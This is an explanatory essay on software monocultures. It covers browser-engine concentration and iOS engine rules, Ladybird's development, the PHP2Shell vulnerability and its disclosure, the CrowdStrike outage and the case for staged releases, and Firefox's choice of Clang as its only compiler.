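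New engines are at the greatest disadvantage. Ladybird is a browser whose engine a small non-profit is writing from scratch. In August 2026 Ladybird (2026) reported that nytimes.com and cnn.com were sending it broken pages. With the engine unchanged, both sites displayed properly once the browser removed the word "Ladybird" from its User-Agent string, the text with which a browser identifies itself, so the sites had been reacting to the name. Ladybird now hides its name from both. This helps its users but makes them harder to count, and developers who see no Ladybird visitors have little reason to test in it.

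Cloudflare's Turnstile, which many sites use to keep out bots, blocked the Ladybird browser until May 2026, according to Ladybird (2026). Cloudflare is one of the project's largest sponsors.

### The case for a single engine, and who would run it

If developers and users are drifting towards one engine anyway, browser makers could accept this and share the work. In *What would a Chromium-only Web look like?* (2022), Mark Nottingham, a veteran of internet standards work, considered this idea after a contact reported that many people in the Chromium community favoured it. He saw some sense in it. Most web specifications are now written as step-by-step algorithms, which are close to code. With one codebase, every browser would read HTML identically, and companies could still compete on features such as privacy.

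Nottingham's objection was about who would make the decisions. The W3C is slow and sometimes dominated by insiders, but it has documented procedures, a right of appeal and leaders chosen by the community. Academics, governments and advocates for disabled users take part alongside the large companies. Chromium publishes its code, but outsiders can't easily see how its developers reach decisions. To gain the right to approve changes, a person must write code, win the support of three people who already have that right and face no objection from the others. Nottingham found no clear way to appeal.

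Nottingham thought governments had mostly left the web to standards bodies because they regarded those bodies as legitimate, and that they would not defer in the same way to a project that Google dominates. He expected them to write their own rules on matters such as encryption and accessibility, and expected those rules to differ from country to country.

Nottingham cited the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) as evidence of deference because it was mainly watching while Google took its plans for cookies through the standards process. But the CMA had obtained legally binding commitments from Google a few months earlier, which weakens the example. The EU also agreed its own rules on browser engines in 2022, when three engines were still in use. Governments evidently step in before the web is Chromium-only, though they might do so more often if it were.

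Chromium's developers disagreed about how popular the idea of a Chromium-only web was. Jake Archibald replied that it was not a goal and that the community did not tolerate the view. Sam Sneddon had heard several people speak well of it and guessed that they were a notable minority. Jeffrey Yasskin didn't want it but thought it fairly likely to happen. Nottingham also conceded that the WHATWG, which browser makers run much like an open-source project, had taken over HTML without visible harm.

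In *The Web Can't Survive a Monoculture* (2019), web developer Pennisi compared browser engines to Linux, which has only one kernel, the core of the operating system. Many groups build their own versions of Linux around that kernel, which gives users a real choice. Brave, Vivaldi and Edge already do something similar with Chromium. For a while, this comparison persuaded Pennisi that one engine might be acceptable.

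Chromium differs from Linux in two ways that weaken the comparison. Anyone who distributes a modified Linux kernel must publish the changes under the same licence, while Chromium's licence lets a company keep its changes secret. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, credits the publishing requirement with preventing rival versions from drifting apart. Google also controls Chromium and has its own commercial interests, whereas no single company controls Linux.

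A dissatisfied group could copy Chromium's code and develop it separately, but Pennisi didn't think this would solve the problem. Two versions of an application can coexist, but a second version of the only web engine would divide the web. Google would probably have to make a very large mistake before anyone tried it. Smaller decisions against users' interests would go unchallenged, and the users with the least influence would suffer most.

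Pennisi concluded that the web might survive on a single engine if many organisations governed it. A foundation that took over Chromium from Google would answer much of the objection to a single engine. In January 2025 the Linux Foundation set up a fund for Chromium, with support from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Opera, but the fund pays for development and does not change who controls the project.

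*Why are Browser Engine Monocultures a bad thing?* (2022) questions whether the engine matters at all. It argues that users don't care whose code decodes their images, that every major engine is open source, and that companies get their power over the web from market share and control of operating systems, so a fourth engine wouldn't reduce it. The iPhone gives this argument some support. But an engine's owner also decides which features exist. Opera and Brave can only add to or remove from what Google supplies, and this takes more work each time Google changes the underlying code.

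A single engine would also leave fewer people trying out different designs. In December 2010 a reader of a Mozilla developer's blog asked why three open-source teams were each building a JavaScript engine, the part of a browser that runs a page's scripts, when they could build one together. In *Please, No Browser Monoculture*, Wirfs-Brock (2010) replied that a team has to choose one approach to ship anything, and often can't tell it chose badly until a rival demonstrates something better. Several teams can test different approaches at once, and because the code is open, they can all copy the best one.

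Rob Lord, a commenter, objected that open-source projects waste effort when they duplicate each other's work. Allen Wirfs-Brock, who edited the JavaScript standard, answered that experts in one group discard ideas and compromise to move forward, and that some duplication is worthwhile. Mozilla was already combining the two approaches, having borrowed small parts of Apple's JavaScript engine that year while continuing to write the rest itself.

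WebAssembly is a good example of what Wirfs-Brock had in mind. Google and Mozilla each tried to let web pages run programs at close to full speed. Google's Native Client ran compiled code in a special format, which other browser makers declined to support. Mozilla's asm.js used a restricted form of JavaScript that already worked everywhere, though more slowly in browsers that weren't optimized for it. The teams learned from both projects, and in 2015 the main browser makers agreed to develop WebAssembly together.

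### The iPhone, a monoculture by rule

On the iPhone, Apple decides how the web works, because rule 2.5.6 of its App Store guidelines requires apps that browse the web to use WebKit, including its JavaScript engine. In London Web Standards' *When Are Third-Party Browser Engines Coming to iOS?* (2026), Alex Moore of the campaign group Open Web Advocacy said that other browser makers can't add a feature Apple has left out. As a result, he said, any site meant to reach iPhone users has to do without it too.

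Moore estimated that people spend about 70 percent of their time on desktop computers in a browser or in programs built with web technology. On phones, the CMA put the web's share at 8 percent. Apple's rule can't explain all of that gap, since native apps also dominate on Android, where browsers can use their own engines.

Apple defends the rule on security grounds. A browser engine constantly processes untrusted pages and has access to passwords and private messages, so attackers often target it. A fast engine also needs a permission that iOS denies to ordinary apps. To run scripts quickly, it translates them into machine code while the page is open, a technique called just-in-time (JIT) compilation. This requires writing new instructions into memory and then running them, which is also what an attacker who has broken into a program wants to do.

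Apple's refusal to let rival browser engines use just-in-time (JIT) compilation would severely handicap them even without App Store rule 2.5.6, which requires browsers to use Apple's WebKit engine. Ladybird's developers spent a long time improving a JavaScript engine without JIT compilation before deciding that they needed it. Ladybird (2026) reported that its score on Octane, a test of script speed, rose 4.7-fold in October 2026, including a jump when the new compiler was turned on.

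As with Chromium, browsers that share WebKit share its fixes and its flaws. Apple's fixes reach every iPhone browser at once, without Google or Mozilla having to merge them, but users have no other engine to switch to while they wait for a fix. In its 2022 study of phone platforms, the CMA found no evidence of material differences in security between WebKit and its rivals.

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, forbids them to impose their own browser engine on other companies. The stated reason is that a platform that imposes an engine also determines what competing browsers and web apps can do. Apple had to comply from 7 March 2024, and responded by letting browser makers apply to use their own engines in the EU, with conditions on security, privacy and quality. For example, an engine must pass 90 percent of the Web Platform Tests, a shared collection of over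 two million small checks on how browsers behave.

By late 2026 no browser maker had moved its EU users on iOS from WebKit to its own engine, according to the open letter to the European Commission in Open Web Advocacy's *Let browsers compete on iOS*. The signatories, who include Mozilla, Vivaldi, Shopify and the Norwegian Consumer Council, blame technical and legal barriers that Apple attached to its permission to use other engines, and they want the Commission to open formal proceedings. Cubbins (2026) reported in *Three years on iOS, Vivaldi explains why it still can’t ditch WebKit* that in September Vivaldi also gave Apple's conditions as its reason for not bringing Chromium to the iPhone.

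Apple's original terms required a browser with its own engine to be a separate app from the one that used WebKit. Google therefore could not have switched Chrome to its own engine through an update, and would have had to persuade each European iPhone user to install a second Chrome. Apple also allowed other engines only in the EU, so a browser maker would have had to maintain one iPhone browser for Europe and another for everyone else. Mozilla complained about this burden as soon as Apple announced its plans in January 2024.

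At a Commission workshop in June 2025, Apple's representatives replied that rival browser makers had everything they needed and had chosen not to release their engines. Both accounts could be true, because a company may be free to port its engine and still decide that one region's users won't repay the cost, especially if it has to win them over again. But the law aims at more than formal permission, so the Commission has to judge whether Apple's conditions are necessary for security or mainly discourage competitors.

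Japan passed a similar law in 2024. It took full effect on 18 December 2025, when Apple opened a programme there for other engines. In the UK, the CMA concluded in March 2025 that Apple's WebKit rule held back competition. In October 2025 it gave Apple "strategic market status", which lets the CMA impose binding requirements on the company but does not by itself lift the WebKit rule.

Opening the iPhone to other browser engines could also make the wider monoculture worse. If Google moved Chrome on iPhones to Blink, Blink would take about five points of market share from WebKit. Developers who now test in WebKit to reach iPhone users would have less reason to do so. Mozilla could put Gecko on iPhones, but its audience there is much smaller than Google's.

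### What it costs to build a new engine

The signatories of the letter want more engines on the iPhone, but few organisations have one to offer. Even WebKit, the parent of Blink, began as a copy of KHTML, an older open-source engine, according to TechSpot's *Ladybird is the first new browser engine in years* (2026). Ladybird's developers did not copy any of these three engines. Its first public alpha, an early test version, came out on 23 November 2026.

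Ladybird's engine is older than the browser's name. According to Mintlify's *About the project*, Andreas Kling's hobby operating system, SerenityOS, gained a simple HTML viewer in June 2019. Kling renamed the browser Ladybird in 2022 and founded a non-profit for it in July 2024 with Chris Wanstrath, a co-founder of GitHub. The time from the first code to the alpha is seven years and five months, while TechSpot counts more than four years of work.

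Ladybird had seven full-time engineers in 2025, according to its website as quoted in Slashdot's *SerenityOS Creator Is Building an Independent, Standards-First Browser Called 'Ladybird'*. Many times that number worked on Firefox's security fixes alone in spring 2026. Landian News' *New Browser Entrant* reported early donations of $1 million from GitHub's founder and $100,000 from Shopify.

Ladybird takes no money from search engines and groups its sponsors by price. If all of them pay the listed rate, three pay $100,000 a year, two pay $50,000, six pay $10,000, twelve pay $5,000 (including an anonymous Chromium developer) and seventeen pay $1,000. The total is $537,000, or about $77,000 for each of seven engineers before other expenses, so the project presumably also relies on individual donations and earlier gifts.

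For that money, the team has nearly caught up with the established engines on the Web Platform Tests. These were the scores at the end of October 2026:

| Browser | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Chrome | 2,244,397 |
| Firefox | 2,189,315 |
| Ladybird | 2,184,722 |
| Safari (preview version) | 2,172,990 |

Ladybird had passed Apple's 90 percent threshold a year earlier (Ladybird, 2025). Its score rose by 75,650 in October 2026, compared with 9,657 in August and 108 in July. Most of the October gain came in five days, after the team told AI coding agents to work through the tests and add whatever was missing.

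These totals grow partly because the test suite grows. Ladybird (2026) reported that about 52,000 of the 63,726 tests it gained in April came from a set of JavaScript tests that the suite had just imported and its engine already passed. The totals also give little idea of how a browser feels to use. In January, Ladybird (2026) made real websites its main priority, after a year of heavy work on test suites and benchmarks.

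AI has also sped up changes to the engine's underlying code. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes moving the first stages of the JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. Kling gave AI models hundreds of small instructions and had other models check the result for mistakes. The port produced about 25,000 lines and took two weeks, compared with the several months Kling would have needed by hand.

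The team could trust the translation because they could compare it with the C++ version. Kling required the output of the two versions to match byte for byte. The Rust version caused no new failures in 52,898 standard JavaScript tests or in 12,461 of Ladybird's own. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running side by side and checked that they agreed on every script. Comparing the two versions would not reveal a bug that the Rust code had inherited from the C++ code.

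In June 2026, the Ladybird browser project stopped accepting code from the public. Kling (2026) explained in *Changing How We Develop Ladybird* that a large contribution used to show that its author had worked hard and probably meant well. Now anyone can produce one quickly, including an attacker who wants to hide a vulnerability in a browser. The project still welcomes bug reports, but it has given up the outside programmers who helped build it. In April, before the change, 35 people had contributed code.

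Ladybird has also stopped writing every part itself. Willison (2026), in *Ladybird’s first alpha release*, lists Google's Skia for drawing, ffmpeg for video and SQLite for storing data among the outside components it still uses. In 2024 the team replaced its own cryptography with the widely used OpenSSL library, according to Ladybird's *News*. These choices are sensible for a small team, but a flaw in Skia could affect Chrome, Firefox and Ladybird together, as the libwebp flaw affected every major browser in 2023.

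An engine with few users can still try ideas that its larger rivals haven't. In most browsers, a long-running script freezes much of the page. In October Ladybird's developers moved styling and layout out of the part of the browser that runs scripts, so animations and menus keep responding while a script is busy. They know of no other browser that fully does this. If it works well, Google and Mozilla can copy it, as Wirfs-Brock would have hoped.

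Kling (2026), in *Ladybird is now in alpha*, warned that some websites won't work and that the browser will sometimes crash. He made no promises about its security and invited experts to attack it. In August the team called its general speed scores modest compared with those of mature engines, though they have risen since. There is no Windows version yet. Simon Willison, a programmer who tried the alpha on its first day, found that it was fast and that most sites worked, including a video compressor that runs inside the page. One of his own more demanding tools failed.

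Servo, another engine outside the big three, began at Mozilla's research group in 2012 and now belongs to the Linux Foundation's European arm. Its developers want other programs to embed it, and it can't yet replace an everyday browser. It turned on CSS Grid, a layout feature many sites use, only in its August 2026 release, according to Servo (2026). The October release, version 0.8.0, contained a record 588 changes and added video captions. Several important features are still off by default, including support for screen readers, advanced 3D graphics and the background scripts that let sites work offline (Servo, 2026). Servo also shares code with Firefox. It uses Mozilla's JavaScript engine, and Firefox has used Servo's code for applying CSS since 2017.

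## PHP2Shell: one runtime behind most websites

A browser engine runs on the visitor's device, while most websites run a program on a server that assembles each page before sending it. On about 70 percent of websites, that program uses PHP. Rasmus Lerdorf started PHP in the mid-1990s as a set of tools for a personal home page, and it grew into a general programming language. WordPress, which runs roughly two fifths of all websites, uses PHP, as do Drupal, Joomla and the software behind Wikipedia.

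The 70 percent figure comes from W3Techs, a survey that counts only websites whose server language it can detect and gives a hobbyist's blog the same weight as Wikipedia. In *PHP2Shell*, Shriki, Dorfman and colleagues (2026) found a similar share when counting organisations, with PHP at 65 percent of those in the data of Wiz, a cloud security company.

### One engine, few alternatives

A runtime is a program that carries out other programs' instructions. PHP's runtime reads a script, translates it into simpler internal instructions and executes them. It usually runs as a group of long-lived processes called workers, each handling many visitors' requests in turn. Its core, the Zend Engine, manages memory and handles errors for every script. A flaw in the engine therefore exposes a website even if the website's own programmers were careful.

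PHP spread because web hosting companies offered it ready-installed on cheap shared servers. People who wrote free website software chose the language that most hosts supported, which gave hosts more reason to support it. For most of its history PHP had no written specification, so a rival runtime had to copy whatever the original did, much as a second implementation of Web SQL would have had to copy SQLite. A rival runtime also had to handle PHP's many extensions, which are written in C and connect directly to the Zend Engine's internals.

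Facebook came closest to providing an alternative. Its HHVM runtime was much faster than the original. In 2014, Wikipedia adopted HHVM and Facebook published a draft specification of PHP. Competition from HHVM helped improve the original runtime, which PHP 7 made up to twice as fast in December 2015, so most hosts had little reason to switch. By then Facebook was writing its own code in Hack, a dialect of PHP. HHVM stopped supporting PHP in 2019, and Wikipedia returned to the original runtime that year.

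Few websites use other PHP runtimes, such as PeachPie, which translates PHP for Microsoft's .NET platform. FrankenPHP, a newer server for PHP, contains the same Zend Engine. The practical alternative is to replace a website's software, such as WordPress, with something written in Python, Java or JavaScript, which takes far longer than switching from Chrome to Firefox.

### From a suspicion to a working attack

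In 2024 the French security firm Quarkslab carried out PHP's first external security audit in years. The audit lasted two months, and a limited budget narrowed its scope, according to *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) from the PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of PHP's developers. While fixing one of the audit's findings, one of those developers noticed signs of a different problem. If a request ran out of memory at the wrong moment, the engine could leave internal data half-finished and later treat it as valid.

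The security team suspected that attackers could exploit this but found no way to do so, and it prioritized flaws with clear consequences. The team also disagreed about the fix. One approach would have broken existing software, another would have made it easier to knock servers offline, and another required changes to a great many extensions. The team made decisions by consensus, so work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed the team's decision-making process and lack of people.

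Early in 2026 the foundation scanned PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, but the danger became clear only in August. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July under Patch the Planet, OpenAI's security programme for open-source projects. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw. On 11 August Calif's researcher Ryan Austin reported a way to run code on a PHP server, with the same cause as the problem from 2024. OpenAI independently reported that cause the same day. Wiz added further routes of attack on 24 August, and OpenAI added more on 18 September.

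The reports led to two catalogue entries, which researchers together call PHP2Shell. CVE-2026-109618 is the memory problem, and CVE-2026-109619 is a related flaw in which a fatal error could leave the engine pointing to memory that belonged to an earlier request. Either could let a stranger run code on a server without a password. Some variants also exposed a worker's memory, which may hold passwords and keys. *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026) traced at least one of the flaws to PHP 5.4, released in 2012.

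### The leak and the patches

PHP's developers planned to release the fixes on 22 October. Before then, the researchers shared details with companies that could prepare protections, including Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com. These companies can filter out suspicious requests before they reach unpatched servers. But telling more companies makes a leak more likely. If 30 organisations each have an independent 2 percent chance of leaking details, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 percent.

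On 17 October, one of Amazon's honeypots (decoy servers that record attacks) received an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon as saying it was unclear how the attacker had learned of the flaw.

The catalogue numbers began circulating online at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, with the wrong release time and a severity score of 10.0 instead of 9.2. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that the release was moved forward a day because waiting had become riskier. Publishing immediately would also have been risky, since the distributors who package PHP for Linux users had not finished their work. At about 20:00 Calif accidentally published a video of its attack, and copies spread before it deleted the video. Amazon saw several attackers trying to exploit the flaw from about 02:00 the next morning.

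PHP 8.5.12, 8.4.27, 8.3.36 and 8.2.35 came out at 14:00 UTC on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report. Officials in several countries, including the United States and Japan, told companies to patch or consider taking their sites down, according to Sabin (2026) in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*. Wikipedia suspended some services, and 4chan went offline until its administrators patched the site. Government bodies in the Netherlands and Finland also took sites down, as Tredger (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call*.

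### How many servers were exposed, and who was hit

W3Techs' figure doesn't show how many servers were vulnerable, because one server can host thousands of websites and PHP is also used outside websites. Adrian Sanabria, a security analyst, pointed out that old home routers, storage devices and Cisco appliances use PHP for their control pages. Many owners don't know these products contain it, a problem that companies also had with libwebp in 2023.

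Wiz reported that, among the servers it monitors, the number of vulnerable machines exposed to the internet fell by about 67 percent in the first six days. The number of organisations with at least one such machine fell by only 47.9 percent, because an organisation still counts until it has dealt with its last machine. If each machine independently has a 67 percent chance of being safe by then, an organisation with two has a 45 percent chance (0.67²) that both are safe.

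PHP's developers released fixes for versions 8.2 and later, but Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that older versions received none. Wiz found that machines running PHP 7.3 or older fell from 8.3 to 5.7 percent of the vulnerable, exposed machines in five days. These figures understate the share without an official fix, because they leave out versions 7.4 to 8.1. If the 67 percent fall happened over the same five days, the number of machines running PHP 7.3 or older dropped by about 77 percent. Since they had no official fix, their owners must mostly have upgraded PHP, shut the machines down or cut them off from the internet.

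The known damage was small for a flaw this widespread. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded a successful attack on a honeypot running PHP 8.4.26, the release just before the fix. On 25 October the security firm Dream found traces of what appeared to be a Chinese, AI-assisted campaign. The attackers had combined PHP2Shell with a second flaw, in the operating system, to take full control of 25 servers, some of them in an environment linked to the US government. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries.

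Check Point, another security company, said the flaws had affected 10 percent of organisations worldwide by 23 October. That figure almost certainly includes failed attempts, because four days later Wiz had seen only a few attempts in its own data and no successes. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* gave a similar account.

Steve Bagley, a computer scientist whose explanation Tsai links to, attributed the limited damage to the way servers distribute work. The attack needs several requests to reach the same worker, and on a busy website other visitors' requests keep interfering. A firewall's control page has few visitors, which may be why firewalls were among the confirmed victims.

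The October patches didn't end the problem, although Wiz had written that they removed every variant of the flaws. Two days after their release, someone published another PHP flaw, CVE-2026-115560, which could also let attackers run code. It got no emergency patch (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*), and its fix had to wait for the November updates (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). On 19 November PHP's developers fixed seven critical flaws, one of them left by the incomplete PHP2Shell fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

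### AI and the price of a flaw

Finding a flaw in a component takes the same effort whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so attackers and defenders both gain the most from searching widely used code. AI reduces that effort, as it did in the searches of Chrome and Firefox, so more people on both sides can look for flaws.

Finding flaws can now cost very little. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a November 2026 run in which AI agents found, confirmed and wrote patches for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel at an API cost of $1.2 million. That is about $1,270 per flaw, not counting the work of building the system or the time maintainers spend checking patches. Each flaw let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it, the kind of second step the attackers in Dream's account needed.

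Defenders can search a component for flaws before anyone else knows there are any to find, and they get help from its developers. But defenders have to find nearly all the serious flaws, while an attacker needs only one or two. They must also get each fix installed on every machine, and making flaws easier to find doesn't speed that up.

In PHP's case, AI found a working attack 12 days after Calif's audit began. A human programmer had suspected the flaw two years earlier. Developing and coordinating the fix took 71 days from the report, and about a third of the exposed machines in Wiz's data were still vulnerable six days after its release.

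Joe Tidy of the BBC, whom Tredger quotes, said that PHP's researchers were right in 2024 but lacked the skill to build an attack without AI. The foundation's account supports that only in part, since the team also couldn't agree on a fix. Their disagreement about side effects ended when a working attack made the problem an emergency. Wiz's researchers make a stronger claim, that AI is closing the gap between flaws that exist and flaws that attackers can use in practice. Their attack required chaining several flaws together and adapting the chain to each target, which AI models let them do for several applications in hours.

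Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that, according to OpenAI, AI found PHP2Shell before attackers did. The public record is consistent with this, since the first known attempt came 67 days after Calif's report. But Calif and OpenAI found the same cause on the same day, and Wiz reported related attacks within two weeks. If searches with similar models tend to find the same flaws, attackers who use those models will probably find them too. This evidence is weaker than three separate discoveries would be, because Calif was using OpenAI's model.

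AI also gives developers more reports to check. From July to mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The team uses AI to sort reports, but a person makes every decision. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage plan that OpenAI drew from the PHP case. Under the plan, a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

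One argument for a dominant browser engine is that its owner can pay for a large security team. PHP has a comparable share of its market but no owner with Google's income, and only a few people know its engine well enough to repair it. Grants and donations paid for the people who worked on the fix full time, eventually around the clock. The foundation has since asked the companies that depend on PHP to pay more towards its security.

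### CrowdStrike: a failure without an attacker

CrowdStrike's Falcon is a security product that monitors computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, where a crash stops the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its Windows customers a small data file of new rules for recognising attacks.

One rule checked a 21st input value, but the program supplied only 20, so Falcon read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's earlier tests had missed the mismatch because their rules accepted anything in the 21st position. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the affected machines loaded it again each time they restarted and crashed before they could receive the correction. Technicians often had to visit each computer and delete the file by hand.

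Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. The harm was far larger than that percentage suggests because large organisations, including airlines, hospitals and banks, favoured Falcon. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. A component can therefore cause a serious correlated failure without dominating the whole market, if many people rely on the organisations that use it.

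Many customers had set Falcon to stay one or two versions behind the newest release. That setting applied only to the program, not to its data files, which went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing those files in stages and letting customers choose when to receive them.

### Fast patches and staged releases

When attackers know about a flaw such as PHP2Shell, that is a reason to update every machine immediately. But an update can itself be faulty, as CrowdStrike's was, which is a reason to release it to a small group first, as Google does with Chrome.

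A vendor can roughly estimate when the wait is worthwhile. Let f be the chance that an update disables the machines that install it, h the daily chance that an attacker breaks into an unpatched machine, and t the number of days that staging delays the main group. If both kinds of failure do equal harm and any fault shows up in the first group, staging is worthwhile as long as f is greater than h × t. With f at 0.001 and h at 0.0001, the wait is worthwhile for up to ten days. If someone publishes a working attack and h rises to 0.01, the limit drops to 0.1 days, or about 2.4 hours.

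Even a short wait can catch a fault that appears quickly. Falcon's faulty file crashed machines almost as soon as they loaded it. If CrowdStrike had first sent it to 1 percent of the machines that eventually crashed, and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. A short wait would miss a fault that takes weeks to appear, or a patch that runs smoothly but leaves part of the flaw open, as PHP's October patch did.

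Staging also has to cover every route by which a change can reach a machine. In December 2025 Cloudflare was changing its filters to protect customers from a newly published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. It released the main change gradually, but it turned off an internal testing tool through a separate system that updated its whole network within seconds. Turning off the tool triggered an old bug, and for about 25 minutes customers who accounted for about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic got errors. The filters that protect unpatched servers are themselves shared components, and their operators are under the most pressure to change them quickly when a serious flaw becomes public.

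PHP has no central updater. Linux distributors package each release, and thousands of hosting companies and administrators install it at different times, so a patch that crashed servers would probably have been noticed before it reached most of them. The same delays left many servers vulnerable for days after the attack became public. Large hosts can keep some of the protection against faulty updates and still patch quickly, because one team can test an update on a few machines and then install it on the rest. DreamHost had patched its entire network by 22 October.

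In November 2026, outages struck Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the country's air traffic system within a week. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, reported warnings from former officials that pressure to fix flaws quickly can raise the risk of downtime. Evidence that this pressure caused the November outages is limited. The director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on urgent patching of flaws that AI had found, according to the Associated Press, but the government and the companies saw no sign that the outages were connected.

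## Firefox's choice of a single compiler

Browser makers also depend on shared components, such as the compilers that turn an engine's source code into a program. In early 2018 Mozilla used three C++ compilers to build Firefox for Windows, macOS, Linux and Android: Microsoft's Visual C++ (MSVC), GCC and Clang. In May, Mozilla engineer Nathan Froyd argued in *when an implementation monoculture might be the right thing* (2018) that using only Clang would probably be better.

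Froyd was uneasy about the proposal because Mozilla asks developers whose websites work only in other browsers to support Firefox as well. He wrote that dropping two compilers was "the exact style of decision" that Mozilla asks web developers not to make. He rated his support for the proposal at 0.6, where 1 means full support.

Mozilla could build Firefox for Windows with Clang largely because Google had funded the necessary work. Clang originally couldn't produce Windows programs that worked with code compiled by MSVC. In 2013 Google formed a team to fix this, and Chrome 64 for Windows switched to Clang in early 2018, according to the LLVM Project Blog's *Clang is now used to build Chrome for Windows* (2018). Chrome for Linux had moved from GCC to Clang in October 2014.

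### What one compiler saves

A programmer who changes Firefox's C++ code has to satisfy every compiler that Mozilla supports. The three compilers had different bugs and supported different parts of the newest C++ standards. Firefox's code contained workarounds for all three, and some improvements stalled because one compiler lacked a feature. Froyd expected a single compiler to remove many of these obstacles. It would also make it easier to update the libraries that Mozilla copies into Firefox, and engineers tuning performance would have only one compiler's output to study.

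The LLVM Project Blog's *Using clang for Chrome production builds on Linux* (2015) had already given figures for some of these difficulties. Chrome's developers were still using six compilers when C++11, a major revision of the language, came out in 2011, and it took more than three years before they could use it in Chromium. Moving to a major new version of MSVC usually took them a year or more, with several rounds of bug reports to Microsoft, whereas they could update Clang every week or two.

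Froyd also valued being able to repair the compiler. Mozilla's engineers can fix a bug in Clang themselves, or copy a fix from LLVM's development version before its next release. This is a good reason to drop MSVC, whose source code is private, but a weaker one to drop GCC, which is also open source. One commenter pointed out, though, that the GCC project requires outsiders to sign over their copyright, in most countries by post, before it accepts their code.

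Froyd noticed another gain only after the switch on Windows. Some of Firefox's fastest code is in assembly language, which lists a processor's instructions one by one. MSVC requires a separate assembler for each type of processor, each with its own syntax, so developers had to copy code by hand or write scripts to convert it. Froyd reported that Clang accepts the same syntax on Windows as on other systems.

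When Chrome switched from MSVC to Clang, developers' local builds took about 15 percent longer. One of the two main program files for 64-bit Windows grew by 10.8 percent, although the installer shrank by 6.3 percent. Google found no difference in stability, and the speeds it measured for the two compilers' builds were within 5 percent of each other.

Froyd doubted that the workarounds would disappear entirely. Developers might even write more of them once they knew exactly which compiler would process their code.

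### Inlining between Rust and C++

Firefox is written partly in C++ and partly in Rust, and functions in the two languages often call each other. Froyd was most enthusiastic about a speed gain that depends on the C++ and Rust compilers both using LLVM.

Suppose a Rust function counts the spaces in a page by calling a C++ function, is_space, to check each character. On a page of a million characters, the program makes a million calls. Each call passes a character, jumps to is_space, makes one comparison and jumps back.

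Compilers avoid this waste by inlining, or copying the body of a small function into the code that calls it. The Rust loop would then contain the comparison itself, and the optimizer could replace 16 separate comparisons with one instruction that checks 16 characters at once.

In an ordinary build, the Rust compiler can't inline is_space because it doesn't have access to the function's body. Clang translates the C++ file into machine code, the Rust compiler does the same for the Rust file, and a linker joins the results. With link-time optimization, both compilers stop at LLVM's intermediate representation, the linker merges the files, and LLVM optimizes them together, regardless of which language each function came from.

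GCC has its own intermediate representation, so LLVM couldn't have merged the two halves if GCC had compiled the C++ code. Mozilla therefore had to use Clang on every platform to get this gain everywhere.

Mozilla's early attempts crashed the LLVM plugin that the linker uses to merge the files. Once the crashes stopped, Firefox worked but had no inlining between C++ and Rust. Clang had marked every function with its target processor type but the Rust compiler hadn't, and LLVM did not inline one function into another if their marks differed. After Mozilla fixed this, it added tests to the Rust compiler to check that small functions are inlined. By September 2019, its releases for Windows, macOS and Linux had used the technique for several months, according to the LLVM Project Blog's *Closing the gap* (2019). Mozilla could then delete Rust code that duplicated C++ functions, because calling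 the C++ versions now added little overhead.

Because of this technique, Mozilla's *Toolchains update policy* also requires Clang and the Rust compiler to use the same version of LLVM, so Mozilla can't freely update one without the other. A bug in that version can affect the code that both compilers produce.

### The objections

Froyd defended the choice by arguing that a website has many visitors, who should be free to choose their browsers, while a compiler has only one user, Mozilla's engineering team. Froyd admitted that this was a weak argument, because a website's owner could also claim to care about only one kind of visitor.

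Several commenters criticised Firefox's move to a single compiler. Froyd had remarked that users would probably accept a compiler monoculture if it made Firefox faster. Cameron Kaiser, who maintained a version of Firefox for old Macs, replied that they would probably accept a browser monoculture too if it made websites faster. Another commenter thought that an organisation with high ideals had to do the extra work that came with them. A third suggested dropping only MSVC and keeping both open-source compilers.

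Linux distributions such as Fedora and Debian usually compile their own copies of Firefox from Mozilla's source code. Many can't release a new version of their system until Firefox works. Some employ GCC developers who can fix compiler problems quickly, and didn't want to rely on a second C++ compiler for such an important program. Firefox's use of Rust had already forced them to accept LLVM.

A GCC developer questioned whether Clang was even the better compiler. The commenter was almost certainly Jan Hubička, who later posted the same test results under his own name. These were his figures for the size of Firefox's machine code:

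| Build | GCC 8 | Clang 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67 MB | 81 MB |
| With link-time optimization | 58 MB | 88–90 MB |

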